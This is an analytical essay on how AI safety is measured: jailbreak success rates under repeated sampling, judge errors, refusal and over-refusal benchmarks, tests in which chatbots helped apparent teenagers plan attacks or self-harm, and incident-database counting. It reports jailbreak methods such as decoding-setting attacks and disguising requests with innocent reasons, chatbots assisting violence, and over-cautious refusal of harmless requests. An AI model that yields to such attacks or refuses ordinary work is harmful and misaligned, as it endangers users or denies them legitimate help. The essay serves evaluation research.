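In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested an attack that varies the settings a model uses to choose its words. They reported a success rate of 89% on a version of Meta's Llama 2, against 31% for a rival attack that adds machine-generated text to the request. Their method produced 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one to be judged. The rival method produced one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues object that the two rates estimate different things, so the gap between them doesn't show which attack is more effective. The rival method refined its added text over 500 steps, and a fairer test could have given it 392 attempts too by using intermediate versions of that text.

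They then repeated part of the experiment. With one answer per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under almost all the settings. When they counted a request as successful if any of 49 answers succeeded, the rate rose as the settings became more random. The added randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it raised the chance for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which was enough to make at least one success in 49 tries likely.

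Repeating each request can also reverse the order of two systems. Suppose System A always gives a harmful answer to 10% of the requests in a test and never to the rest, while System B has a 5% chance of giving one to any request. On a single try, System A's rate of harmful answers is twice System B's. After 50 tries per request, System A has still given harmful answers to only 10% of the requests, while System B has given at least one to about 92%. A company worried about people who ask once and give up might reasonably prefer System B, and one worried about a patient attacker should prefer System A. Either rate is sensible to measure, as long as testers use the same one for both systems.

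In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests that Junjie Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of 17 attack methods. They sent each request, unmodified, to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and collected 50 answers to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. On the same model, Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best of their 17 methods, and only 31% for unmodified requests tried once. Much of the best method's apparent success may therefore have come from repetition. Chu and colleagues had reported rates below 60% for most of the other methods, which suggests that repeating an unmodified request would have worked better than using those methods. The two experiments used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, though Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree in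 most cases.

### The requests in the test

Llama 2 was among the most cautious models in the comparison. The least cautious model gave apparently harmful answers to 52% of the unmodified requests. In a few categories, such as adult content, rates reached 80% to 94%. Given these rates and the 31% for a single try, either the systems had hardly any safeguards or many of the requests were not dangerous.

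Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that one under adult content asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They also compared all ten requests under political activities with the version of OpenAI's usage policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one request would clearly violate the policy. Seven were borderline, and complying with the other two would not violate it on any reasonable reading.

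Many of the ten requests began with "Can you", so a model could answer yes without doing the task. When asked whether it could generate campaign materials for different demographic groups, Llama 3 said it could and asked for details, apparently interpreting the request as being about a marketing campaign. Asked for persuasive scripts for calling constituents, it produced a bland template with blanks for the candidate's name and office. It refused the only clear violation, a request about using AI-generated messages to target undecided voters.

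Chu and colleagues wrote that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. If they tried each of the ten requests equally often, then at a success rate of 80% the one clear violation can account for at most an eighth of the successes. The rest came from requests that OpenAI's policy arguably or certainly allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues give their reasons for judging each of the seven borderline requests as they did, so a critic can dispute those verdicts one by one.

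Giving every system the same ten requests cancels out the requests' faults only if those faults affect every system equally. They may not, because a model that answers a "Can you" request with a yes and a request for details may score worse than a model that declines, although neither has written any propaganda. Comparisons between kinds of harm are even less reliable. Testers rarely check that the requests in one category are as hard to refuse as those in another, so a system with a higher rate of harmful answers for adult content than for crime may simply have faced adult-content requests that were harder to refuse.

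### Mistakes by the judge

Suppose now that the requests are well chosen and, setting aside the disputed labels discussed earlier, that everyone agrees which answers are harmful. The judge will still make mistakes. Let $a$ be the true rate of harmful answers. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of the harmful answers that it flags, and its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of the harmless answers that it flags. The flagged answers are the harmful ones it caught plus the harmless ones it flagged by mistake, so the expected reported rate $r$ is

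$$r=\text{TPR}\times a+\text{FPR}\times(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The reported rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. The table shows the error rates that produce this result in a test of 1,000 answers from each system, 500 of them harmful.

| | System A | System B |
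|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 380 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 80 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Judge's mistakes | 200 | 200 |
| Reported rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 200 mistakes about each system, but most of its mistakes about System A are harmful answers it missed, while most of those about System B are false alarms. A tester who published only the judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference.

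The formula also contains some good news for people who rank systems. Rearranged, it is

$$r=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,a.$$

If the judge's false positive and false negative rates are the same for every system, and it is more likely to flag a harmful answer than a harmless one, then a system with a higher true rate of harmful answers also has a higher expected reported rate. The judge's errors do shrink the expected gap between systems.

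A judge's errors shrink the measured difference between systems, which matters most when harmful answers are rare. If a judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, two systems with true harmful-answer rates of 1% and 2% have expected reported rates of 5.85% and 6.7%. The second system gives harmful answers twice as often, but a reader would probably call the two equal, and about 85% of the answers flagged for the first system would be harmless.

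Judges often have different error rates for different systems. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested attacks on several models in 2024 and noticed that both of their judges frequently labelled a distinctive type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models. Researchers have also found that language models acting as judges tend to favour their own answers.

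The choice of judge can even change which system looks worse. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a table from the same work by Andriushchenko and colleagues that gives one attack's success rates under two judges. Under a judge that applied fixed rules, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. Either at least one judge put the models in the wrong order or the two judges applied different definitions of harm, and the rates don't show which. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the judge's error rates separately for each system. To do this, testers check a sample of each system's answers against a better standard, usually by hand, and they can then use the sample to correct the rates.

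### What a refusal means

Refusals are easier to identify than harmful answers, but a refusal rate is hard to interpret. A chatbot that declines 95 of 100 requests about poisons may have detected that the people asking mean harm. It may instead decline any request that mentions poison, including one from a parent whose toddler has eaten a berry. Or it may lack the chemistry knowledge to give a useful answer.

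Yu and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a model from 2019 that could not have helped anyone design a weapon. A safety test might therefore rate GPT-5 as less safe than GPT-2, although GPT-5 is far better at recognising what a user wants. When an old model is compared with a new one, or a small one with a large one, a lack of ability can easily look like good safeguards.

Testers detect over-caution by adding harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, contains 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. One of the safe requests asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. In 2024, Justin Cui and colleagues released OR-Bench, a much larger, automatically generated collection. They found that models that rejected more of the dangerous requests usually rejected more of the harmless ones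 too, so a high refusal rate may be partly due to over-caution.

Testers need a different check for incapacity. StrongREJECT, a test that Alexandra Souly and colleagues published in 2024, scores an answer on whether the model refused and, if it did not, on how specific and convincing the answer is. They found that attacks that got past a model's refusals often lowered the quality of its answers. An attack can therefore have a high success rate but give the attacker very little help. Testers can also ask neutral questions of similar difficulty to see what a model can do.

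With invented figures, three systems that have the same refusal rate for dangerous requests might look like this:

| System | Dangerous requests declined | Harmless lookalikes declined | Neutral questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well judged | 95% | 5% | 90% |
| Over-cautious | 95% | 60% | 90% |
| Incapable | 95% | 60% | 10% |

A developer who published only the first column would make the three systems look equally safe. But the other columns depend on their own judges and definitions.

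Some good responses are neither refusals nor full answers. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed training models to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules, instead of choosing between compliance and refusal. Such a model might answer a question about a dangerous drug combination by explaining the danger and leaving out the doses. If an earlier model had refused the question, a tester who measured safety by counting refusals would record the new answer as a loss of safety.

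A refusal rate also does not reflect how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose estimating exposure by multiplying the share of test requests that a model does not refuse by the share of real conversations in which such requests occur. Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, and WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of the test requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05% of real use, giving an estimated exposure of about one in 100,000. It refused 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93% of real use, giving about 900 in 100,000. The estimated exposure is therefore about 800 times higher for sexual content, although the refusal rates differ by only 13 percentage points.

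Two of the four results in the published table do not follow from the formula. Yu and colleagues report about 1,150 in 100,000 for violence and extremism and 120 for sexual content, but their inputs yield about 150 and 900, which reverses the order of the two categories. The method also counts every response that is not a refusal as harmful, including a reply to a message about self-harm that offers sympathy and a crisis line number.

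### Ten chatbots and 18 planned attacks

In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also made the estimate of 3 million Grok images, published a comparison of ten popular chatbots. The Center called its report *Killer Apps*. Its researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland, according to *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026), an AFP story in Malay Mail. The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* dates the tests to November and December 2025 and describes 18 scenarios, nine in each country, which included school shootings, stabbings, bombings and assassinations.

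Each scenario began with two messages containing cues such as racist remarks or signs of distress, followed by two requests for help. The researchers ran every combination twice and collected 720 answers, or 72 per chatbot, according to Gizmodo. The cues are a strength of the design, because a request for a map of a school is harmless in most conversations but alarming after such messages. The scenarios were also realistic enough. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* notes that the man behind an explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT for guidance on explosives.

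Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers, including Perplexity in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Snapchat's My AI refused in 54% of cases and Claude in 68%, according to HuffPost Greece's *Έρευνα*.

The test provides only weak evidence that Claude refuses more often than My AI. Claude refused in 49 of its 72 answers (68%) and My AI in 39 of 72 (54%). The 95% margin of error on this difference of 14 percentage points is about 16 points, even if all the answers are independent of one another. They probably are not, since each chatbot answered four requests about the same plot and answers to one plot are likely to resemble each other. The headline figure of eight in ten could also have changed with a few different answers. If every answer that was not a refusal counted as help, four fewer refusals from My AI would have made it nine in ten.

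Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between Claude's rate of at most 32% and Perplexity's 100%, even if the 18 scenarios were the only independent observations.

The comparison also depends on whether it counts scenarios or single answers. Meta AI and Perplexity both assisted in all 18 scenarios, so they tie by scenario, but Meta AI did slightly better on single answers. If each of Claude's four answers in a scenario had an independent 32% chance of helping the attacker, Claude would have helped at least once in 79% of scenarios. That figure is hypothetical, and the true one is probably lower because answers within a scenario tend to be alike, but reporting it would have made Claude look much worse based on the same conversations.

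Security Management also reports that Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses and refused in 68%. If both percentages refer to the same 72 answers, at least six of them discouraged the user without refusing. The tester has to decide whether to count an answer as a failure if it urges a boy to talk to somebody but also tells him something about rifles.

Perplexity ranked worst by the count of helpful answers, but the Center called Character.AI "uniquely unsafe". The Center had found seven cases in which Character.AI encouraged violence, including one that suggested using a gun on the head of a health insurance company. Its researchers evidently thought these few answers were worse than a larger number that provided information without urging anyone to act, a difference that the assistance rates don't show.

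A Google spokesperson told AFP that the researchers had tested "an older model that no longer powers Gemini". If so, the result is still valid for the Gemini that teenagers could use in late 2025, but it is poor evidence about the one available to them in March. Meta said that it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem, which would make its 97% figure out of date too. NDTV's *Major AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan School Shootings, Bombings* reports that the Center's researchers, who had praised Claude, were uncertain how it would behave in a new test, given Anthropic's decision to drop a long-standing safety pledge.

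Google also said the newer model had provided nothing "actionable" beyond what people can find in a library or on the open web. This claim raises the pre-emption problem again and doesn't settle whether a chatbot should give the information to a boy who has just hinted at an attack. Google said its model had responded appropriately to "the vast majority" of prompts, which is too imprecise to compare with a percentage.

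All 18 scenarios concerned violence, so the comparison doesn't show how often the chatbots with better scores would refuse harmless questions. A chatbot that refused every question about schools or rifles would have come first. To find out whether Claude could tell dangerous requests from harmless ones or was just cautious, the researchers would have needed to ask it similar questions as a hunter or as a pupil looking for the sports hall.

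### One chatbot at 41% and 82%

In November 2026 the Center published another report on ChatGPT, *Safety Not Found*. According to Independent en Español's *ChatGPT escribió una nota suicida para un “adolescente”*, the Center's researchers opened four accounts in Ireland, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, gave each the birth date of a 13-year-old, and linked each to a parent's account. They asked about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders and drug abuse. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it gave instructions, encouragement or other information that could enable such behaviour, or if it presented the behaviour as positive or normal. An answer with harmful material still counted if it also included warnings or crisis numbers.

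By this definition, 41% of the answers were harmful. The figure was 82% when the researchers included attempts to get round the safeguards, for instance by giving an innocent reason for the request. Both figures come from the same chatbot in the same accounts. Comparing the 41% with a rival's result that included such attempts would repeat the mistake that Chouldechova and colleagues found in research on attacks.

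The 82% is harder to interpret. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) presents it as the share of harmful answers when the researchers used these techniques. If so, disguising a request doubled the rate. If the researchers instead counted a question as failed when either its plain or its disguised version drew a harmful answer, the 82% is a rate over several tries. Disguised requests would then have drawn harmful answers to 41 of every 59 questions that ChatGPT handled safely at first, or about 69%. The 82% cannot be an average over equal numbers of plain and disguised requests, because the disguised ones would need a rate of 123%.

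OpenAI said that it was reviewing the findings but that the method did not reflect typical use. That is probably true, and it is a good reason not to conclude that 41% of what ChatGPT tells teenagers about these subjects is harmful. But the Center was testing whether safeguards hold when a child asks for something dangerous, which does not require showing that most children ask for such things. The test does depend on whether a determined 13-year-old would behave as the researchers did, and most 13-year-olds could easily invent an excuse.

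OpenAI made a more specific objection to another study the same month. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, had tested the version of ChatGPT for teenagers with about 4,000 prompts and concluded that it posed "unacceptable risks". In Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), OpenAI replied that most of the tests may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. If so, the study would not show whether alerts to parents work. An overall verdict on 4,000 prompts cannot settle this without the times at which the testers linked the accounts and sent the prompts.

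In 2025, the Center's *Fake Friend* report found that 638 of 1,200 ChatGPT responses, or 53%, were harmful. The later figure of 41% does not establish that ChatGPT has improved, because the two sets of responses were collected differently. CommBox's *Fake friend* explains that the 1,200 responses came through the interface that ChatGPT offers to software developers, whereas the later ones came from teenagers' accounts with parental controls. The difference might reflect a better model, the extra protections on those accounts or a different set of questions.

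The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) handled this better in its audit by testing the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude separately from the developer versions. It treated the gap between the two as the safety that the consumer product adds. In 145 of 420 attacks over several turns (35%), the system produced the harmful content in full. The Centre cautions that this figure combines systems that almost always refuse with much weaker ones.

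The Center for Countering Digital Hate also compared two models under matching conditions, sending the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and its predecessor GPT-4o. Tom Quinn reports that 63 of GPT-5's answers were harmful, against 52 of GPT-4o's. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the gap of 9 percentage points would have a margin of error of nearly 13 percentage points, and chance could easily explain it.

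Since both models answered the same prompts, comparing their results prompt by prompt could show more clearly whether the difference between GPT-5's 63 failures and GPT-4o's 52 is due to chance. If GPT-5 failed on 11 prompts that GPT-4o handled safely, and the reverse never happened, chance would be a poor explanation. If GPT-5 alone failed on 36 prompts and GPT-4o alone on 25, the totals would be the same, but the difference could well be luck. Telling these cases apart requires a list of which prompts each model failed, but not an interpretation of any conversation.

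The models also differed, by more than chance would explain, in how often they encouraged follow-up prompts. GPT-5 did so in 99% of its responses and GPT-4o in 9%, according to the Center's summary for Better Internet for Kids (2026). An offer to continue a conversation about eating disorders can be a danger or an opportunity to help, depending on what the chatbot offers to do next.

### What a fixed test can support

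Testers can still rank systems. If they send the same requests to every system, allow the same number of tries, use one judge and report the judge's error rates for each system, they rule out most of the rival explanations for a large gap. A large gap can be convincing even when some of that information is missing. Suppose Perplexity and Claude were equally likely to help an attacker in the March test, and the judge created the difference. By the formula above, Perplexity's reported rate could be 100% only if the judge flagged every harmless answer it gave, while passing most of Claude's answers. Reading a few dozen transcripts would be enough to confirm or refute that.

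A fixed test loses its value if developers train their next model on its questions, deliberately or not, because the new model may refuse those requests and still answer others like them. Testers who want to compare successive models therefore need to keep some requests secret, replace them from time to time, and show that the new requests are about as difficult as the old ones. Identical wording is also not always right. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a system for use in Canada, where testers need one definition of toxic speech but separate procedures for English and French.

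The March comparison supports the limited conclusion that, in late 2025, Claude was much less likely than Perplexity or Meta AI to help a boy who seemed to be planning one of these 18 attacks. A parent could reasonably act on that. The 720 answers do not establish that Claude was safer than My AI, and finding out which chatbot would treat an anxious teenager well would require a different test.

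## Comparing periods by counts of incidents

People who want to know whether AI does more harm than it used to mostly rely on public databases of incidents, whose totals keep growing. The fourth premise, that counts also change for reasons other than harm, applies especially to these totals. Testers comparing two chatbots can send both the same requests, but the people who compile these databases can't control how much the public uses AI or which harms come to light.

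### Where the entries come from

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to submit published reports, mostly news articles. As Richards, Benn and Zilka explain in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), contributors need only a "plausible argument" that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Editors review each submission and group reports of the same event under one incident. In March 2025 the database held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. Its founders modeled it on aviation safety databases, but while specialists investigate air accidents, most AIID entries contain only what journalists found out.

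Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database in 2026, and 5,866 submissions. Of the submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Richards and colleagues found that most contributors send one report and a handful send hundreds, so the average is misleading. The total partly reflects how many people record incidents and how hard they work, as with the juvenile caseloads of the two Californian communities.

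The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies much more on software. A news platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. The software handles four days of news at a time, so it may treat articles that appear further apart as separate events. Suppose a man dies in February, his family sues in August and the company settles the following January. The monitor could record three incidents for one death, one of them in the year after he died. It also picks up articles that discuss trends or possible dangers but describe no particular event.

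Both databases miss most harms. For a harm to be counted, someone has to notice it, recognise that AI played a part, record it and pass the record to a person who will publish it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. If each of these six steps keeps 70% of the cases that reach it, the database includes about 12% of all harms. If each step keeps 80%, the database includes about 26%, so the count more than doubles even if the amount of harm stays the same.

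The steps also make some harms more likely to be counted than others. A shocking reply from an American chatbot may spread across social media and prompt a statement from the company. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the pattern.

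### The denominator problem

The three factors behind an incident count, introduced in the first section, can be written as a product. If $E$ is exposure, $h$ is the number of harms per use and $r$ is the share of harms that reach the database, the expected count is

$$C=E\times h\times r.$$

Suppose people use a system a million times in one year, it causes 100 harms, and a database records 10% of them, for a count of 10. The next year, people use it 3 million times, it causes 150 harms, and the database records 20% of them, perhaps because journalists have become interested. The count has tripled to 30, while harm per use has halved. Very different levels of use, harm and recording could also have produced the same two counts.

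| | First year | Second year: more use, better reporting | Second year: a worse system | Second year: better reporting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 3 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Harms | 100 | 150 | 300 | 100 |
| Share recorded | 10% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Count | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Harms per million uses | 100 | 50 | 300 | 100 |

In the first of these histories, an engineer could truthfully say that the system had become twice as safe, even though a charity that supports victims had 50% more people to help. So even someone who knows all three factors has to decide which question the comparison should answer.

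*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls the lack of data on exposure the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Hiring is one of its examples. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes, because employers don't have to disclose this and vendors don't report it. For deepfakes, it isn't even clear whether the denominator should be the number of fake files, the number of people who see them or the number of situations in which one could do damage.

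Hospitals have better records, but Santoro finds at least three plausible denominators there too. They could count every output of a model, every decision in which a clinician responds to one, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. The choice of denominator can create an apparent trend. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital links 20 injuries a year to care involving AI, in 10,000 patient encounters, 50,000 decisions and 1 million model outputs. It then installs software that doubles the outputs to 2 million by generating background risk scores that nobody reads. If nothing else changes, injuries per output fall by half, but injuries per decision stay the same.

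Santoro is right that a count without a denominator cannot show whether the system is becoming safer. But he goes too far when he calls such a count uninterpretable, since a count of 20 confirmed injuries still shows that 20 injuries occurred.

### Separating use from danger

Santoro came across the problem while advising the project that produced the framework of Mengesha and colleagues, which tries to estimate exposure and harm separately. In this framework, an analyst begins with a monitoring question that has four parts, abbreviated SORT: who or what is at risk (the subject), what exposes them (the opportunity), which harmful event to count (the risk event) and over what period (the timeframe). For example, an analyst would ask "Among US teenagers who use companion chatbots, how many injure themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, per calendar year?" rather than "Are chatbots getting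 more dangerous?" A question can have all four parts even if nobody can answer it.

Next, the analyst estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available. Mengesha and colleagues rank the evidence in four tiers. The top tier is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as a register of crashes. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources into an estimate. If that isn't possible either, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst abstains. Many people who compile statistics find it hard to publish "we do not know", so a rule that requires it is useful.

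If both trends are clear enough, their directions place the question in one of four trajectories.

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

The history with 3 million uses and 150 harms counts as mitigating, although 50 more people were harmed than in the year before. Mengesha and colleagues accept this and tell readers to look at the underlying estimates as well. Their method also compares only two totals, so a problem that arose in spring and disappeared by autumn would look like a steady change.

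Mengesha and colleagues tried the framework on several questions and had to abstain on some of them. In the yearly reports of the telecoms company Verizon, data breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300 over the same two periods. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations gave Verizon their data. Someone who saw only the counts for large financial firms could have concluded that those firms had become much safer.

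### Chatbots and self-harm, 2024 to 2025

The main case study covers conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The event to count is a conversation in which the AI system encourages these or fails to discourage them. A language model searched the AIID for matching entries and estimated how many instances of harm each one described. It found 2 entries for 2024, with an estimated total of 2 instances, and 12 entries for 2025, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025.

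Mengesha and colleagues then looked at the entries. Both 2024 entries concerned a single person's suicide. Of the 12 from 2025, six concerned individuals, three reported safety tests, and three were composites that described a general problem. Two of the composites account for nearly all the increase. One covers chatbot personas judged to promote harm, including self-harm, and the other covers a statement by OpenAI.

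In that statement, published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI gave the estimate quoted in the first section, that around 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal intent. News outlets converted this share into a number of people. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) applies it to more than 800 million weekly users to get over a million people a week, and changes OpenAI's "around 0.15%" to "precisely 0.15 percent". OpenAI had estimated the number of users in distress worldwide, but the figure was later used in a harm count as if it measured bad replies to users in the United States.

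The model's range doesn't fit the news reports either, since even its upper end is far below a million. Mengesha and colleagues do not publish how the range divides between the two entries. They tested the model against human raters, and on questions about chatbots its answers agreed with the raters' about as well as the raters' answers agreed with one another. But the published test covers only whether an entry matches the question, not how many instances of harm the entry describes, which is where the problem arose. By default, the model was also given only an entry's title, short description and list of parties, not the articles behind it.

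The OECD monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composites, one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025, which had harmed four people between them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID: instances of harm, as the model estimated them | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | About 5,000 to 55,000 times |
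| AIID: entries about individuals | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| OECD monitor: separate cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

Counts made after someone had read the entries showed a threefold rise in both databases, but the numbers were tiny, with the AIID's rising from two to six. If each of those eight cases were equally likely to fall in either year, six or more would fall in 2025 about one time in seven. The framework's own rule is to draw no trend from a database with fewer than three matches in either period, which excludes the AIID. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless describe the database figures as pointing in the same direction as their main estimate.

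That estimate is based on usage figures rather than the databases. The number of weekly ChatGPT users, the US share of those users and ChatGPT's market share imply that about 34 million people in the United States used such systems weekly in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. Applying OpenAI's figure of 0.15% to every week of both years gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The estimated rate of bad replies, based on OpenAI's comparisons of successive models, is 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Exposure tripled while harm rose by a factor of about 1.7, so harm per conversation fell by over 40% and the question counts as mitigating.

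The harm estimate is exposure multiplied by the rate of bad replies, so dividing harm by exposure simply returns that rate, which was 60% in 2024 and averaged about 33% in 2025. The user numbers affect the 2025 average only by giving more weight to the later, busier months. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore rests on OpenAI's results for its own models, which were applied to all its competitors. Because OpenAI had picked the test conversations for their difficulty, it is very unlikely that chatbots really answered 60% of such conversations badly in 2024, at least by a definition that most people would recognise.

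The direction may still be right. OpenAI also estimated, from real traffic rather than tests, that its safeguards and improved model had cut inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If the true rates of bad replies were a tenth of those in the case study in both years, there would have been 240,000 bad conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, which is the same trend. This is the strongest form of the argument from stable bias, but it doesn't cover chatbots that OpenAI did not test. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the prominent cases involve teenagers, and that character platforms are popular with teenagers. Conversations on those platforms could have become worse while the average improved.

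They assign probabilities of 58.6% to mitigating, 9.8% to escalating and 31.6% to unclassifiable. To get these, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and drew all four at random, independently of one another. But harm and exposure share the same user numbers, so if those numbers are 30% too high in one year, both estimates rise together and their ratio doesn't change. The simulation therefore includes uncertainty about user numbers that mostly cancels out. The uncertainty about OpenAI's test conversations is more serious, and the two factors are rough guesses that may or may not cover it.

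OpenAI cautions that the events behind the 0.15% figure are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result considerably. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users are at risk, and the detector finds 135 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, about 100 people. The reported share is 0.235%. If an update then halves the false alarms, the share falls by 21%, to 0.185%, even though no user's state of mind has changed.

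### What the dead of other conflicts taught

Statisticians who study killings in wars have worked with incomplete lists for much longer. A journalist once asked the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) for its list of documented deaths in Syria to make a graphic of deaths over time. HRDAG refused, and its *Why raw data doesn’t support analysis of violence* explains why with an imaginary example in which 150 people are killed on Thursday, 150 on Friday and 160 on Saturday. Observers record two-thirds of the killings on Thursday, 80% on Friday, when they work harder, and half on Saturday, when some stay at home. Their counts are therefore 100, 120 and 80, which peak on Friday and are lowest on Saturday, the day with the most killings.

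Such a list is a convenience sample, meaning data that are neither complete nor randomly selected. Adding cases to a random sample brings the estimate closer to the truth, but a list that over-represents certain cases can continue to do so as it grows. HRDAG's *Convenience Samples* reports that researchers who relied on one such list in Sierra Leone would have named the wrong abuse as the most common. It recommends using these lists for individual case records and as context for other research, but not inferring patterns from a single list.

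Price and Ball (2014), in *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict*, describe a selection bias that depends on the size of an event. Four groups recorded deaths in the Syrian governorate of Tartus. All four records peak in May 2013, the month of an alleged massacre in Banias. Three show little violence before or after it. The fourth shows killings increasing every month for a year beforehand, so anyone without that record would have thought the massacre was an isolated outbreak. In Iraq, another team compared a public count of deaths with the US military's records. Of the events with at least 20 deaths, 94.1% appeared in both, compared with only 17.4% of killings of one person.

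Price and Ball add that using more sources does not fix the problem if the sources share the same interests, as news organisations often do. The same probably holds for AI incidents. A death that leads to a lawsuit will appear in every database, while a faulty model that wrongly denies small loans to a thousand people may appear in none. If reporters lose interest in chatbots next year and turn to robots, the trends in both will shift with the coverage.

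### Estimating what no list contains

Two incomplete lists can reveal something that neither shows alone. Suppose list A has 120 events, list B has 80, and 24 events are on both. List A thus contains 24 of B's 80 events, or 30%. If the lists are independent, A should contain about 30% of all events, including those that nobody recorded, so there are about 120 ÷ 0.3 = 400 events. In general, with $M$ shared events,

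$$N=\frac{A\times B}{M}.$$

The two lists together name 176 different events, so the estimate implies another 224 that are on neither.

Ecologists developed the method to count animals, and HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation* sets out the four conditions it needs. The set of events must not change during the count, every event must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, being on one list must not affect the chance of being on the other, and the analyst must recognise every event that appears on both.

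Matches are easy to miss, and missing them inflates the estimate. If the analyst finds only 16 of the 24 shared events, the estimate rises from 400 to 600. Eight false matches added to the 24 real ones would lower it to 300. One AI database might have an entry about the death of a teenager in Florida, and another an entry about a lawsuit against a chatbot company. To tell whether the two entries concern the same teenager, someone has to compare names, dates and places.

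This supports the critics of bare counts, though less than it might seem. Another part of HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation* describes how software proposes likely matches, people label some of the pairs, and the software learns from their decisions. HRDAG prefers this to matching entirely by hand because human judgments drift, while software gives the same answer every time. The people labeling pairs answer a fixed question, whether two records describe the same event, so they have to read the records but don't need to interpret what happened.

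Lack of independence between databases is a more serious obstacle for AI incidents. The AIID and the OECD monitor both depend on the news, so an event listed in one is more likely to be listed in the other. HRDAG (2015) explains that this kind of dependence makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 400 harmful events and newspapers cover 100 of them. One database lists 80 of these, the other lists 60, and 48 appear in both. The formula gives 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100, which is the number of events the newspapers covered and leaves out the other 300.

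With three or more lists, statisticians can model dependence between the lists, and they can make separate estimates for groups of events that are reported at different rates. For Peru's civil war, HRDAG estimated killings by state forces and by the Shining Path guerrillas separately, because the guerrillas' killings were much less likely to be reported. But every such model requires an assumption about the events on no list, and statisticians cannot test that assumption with the lists. A third list of AI incidents would help most if it came from outside the press, for example from hospital admissions, insurance claims or complaints to a regulator.

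### Minimums and large changes

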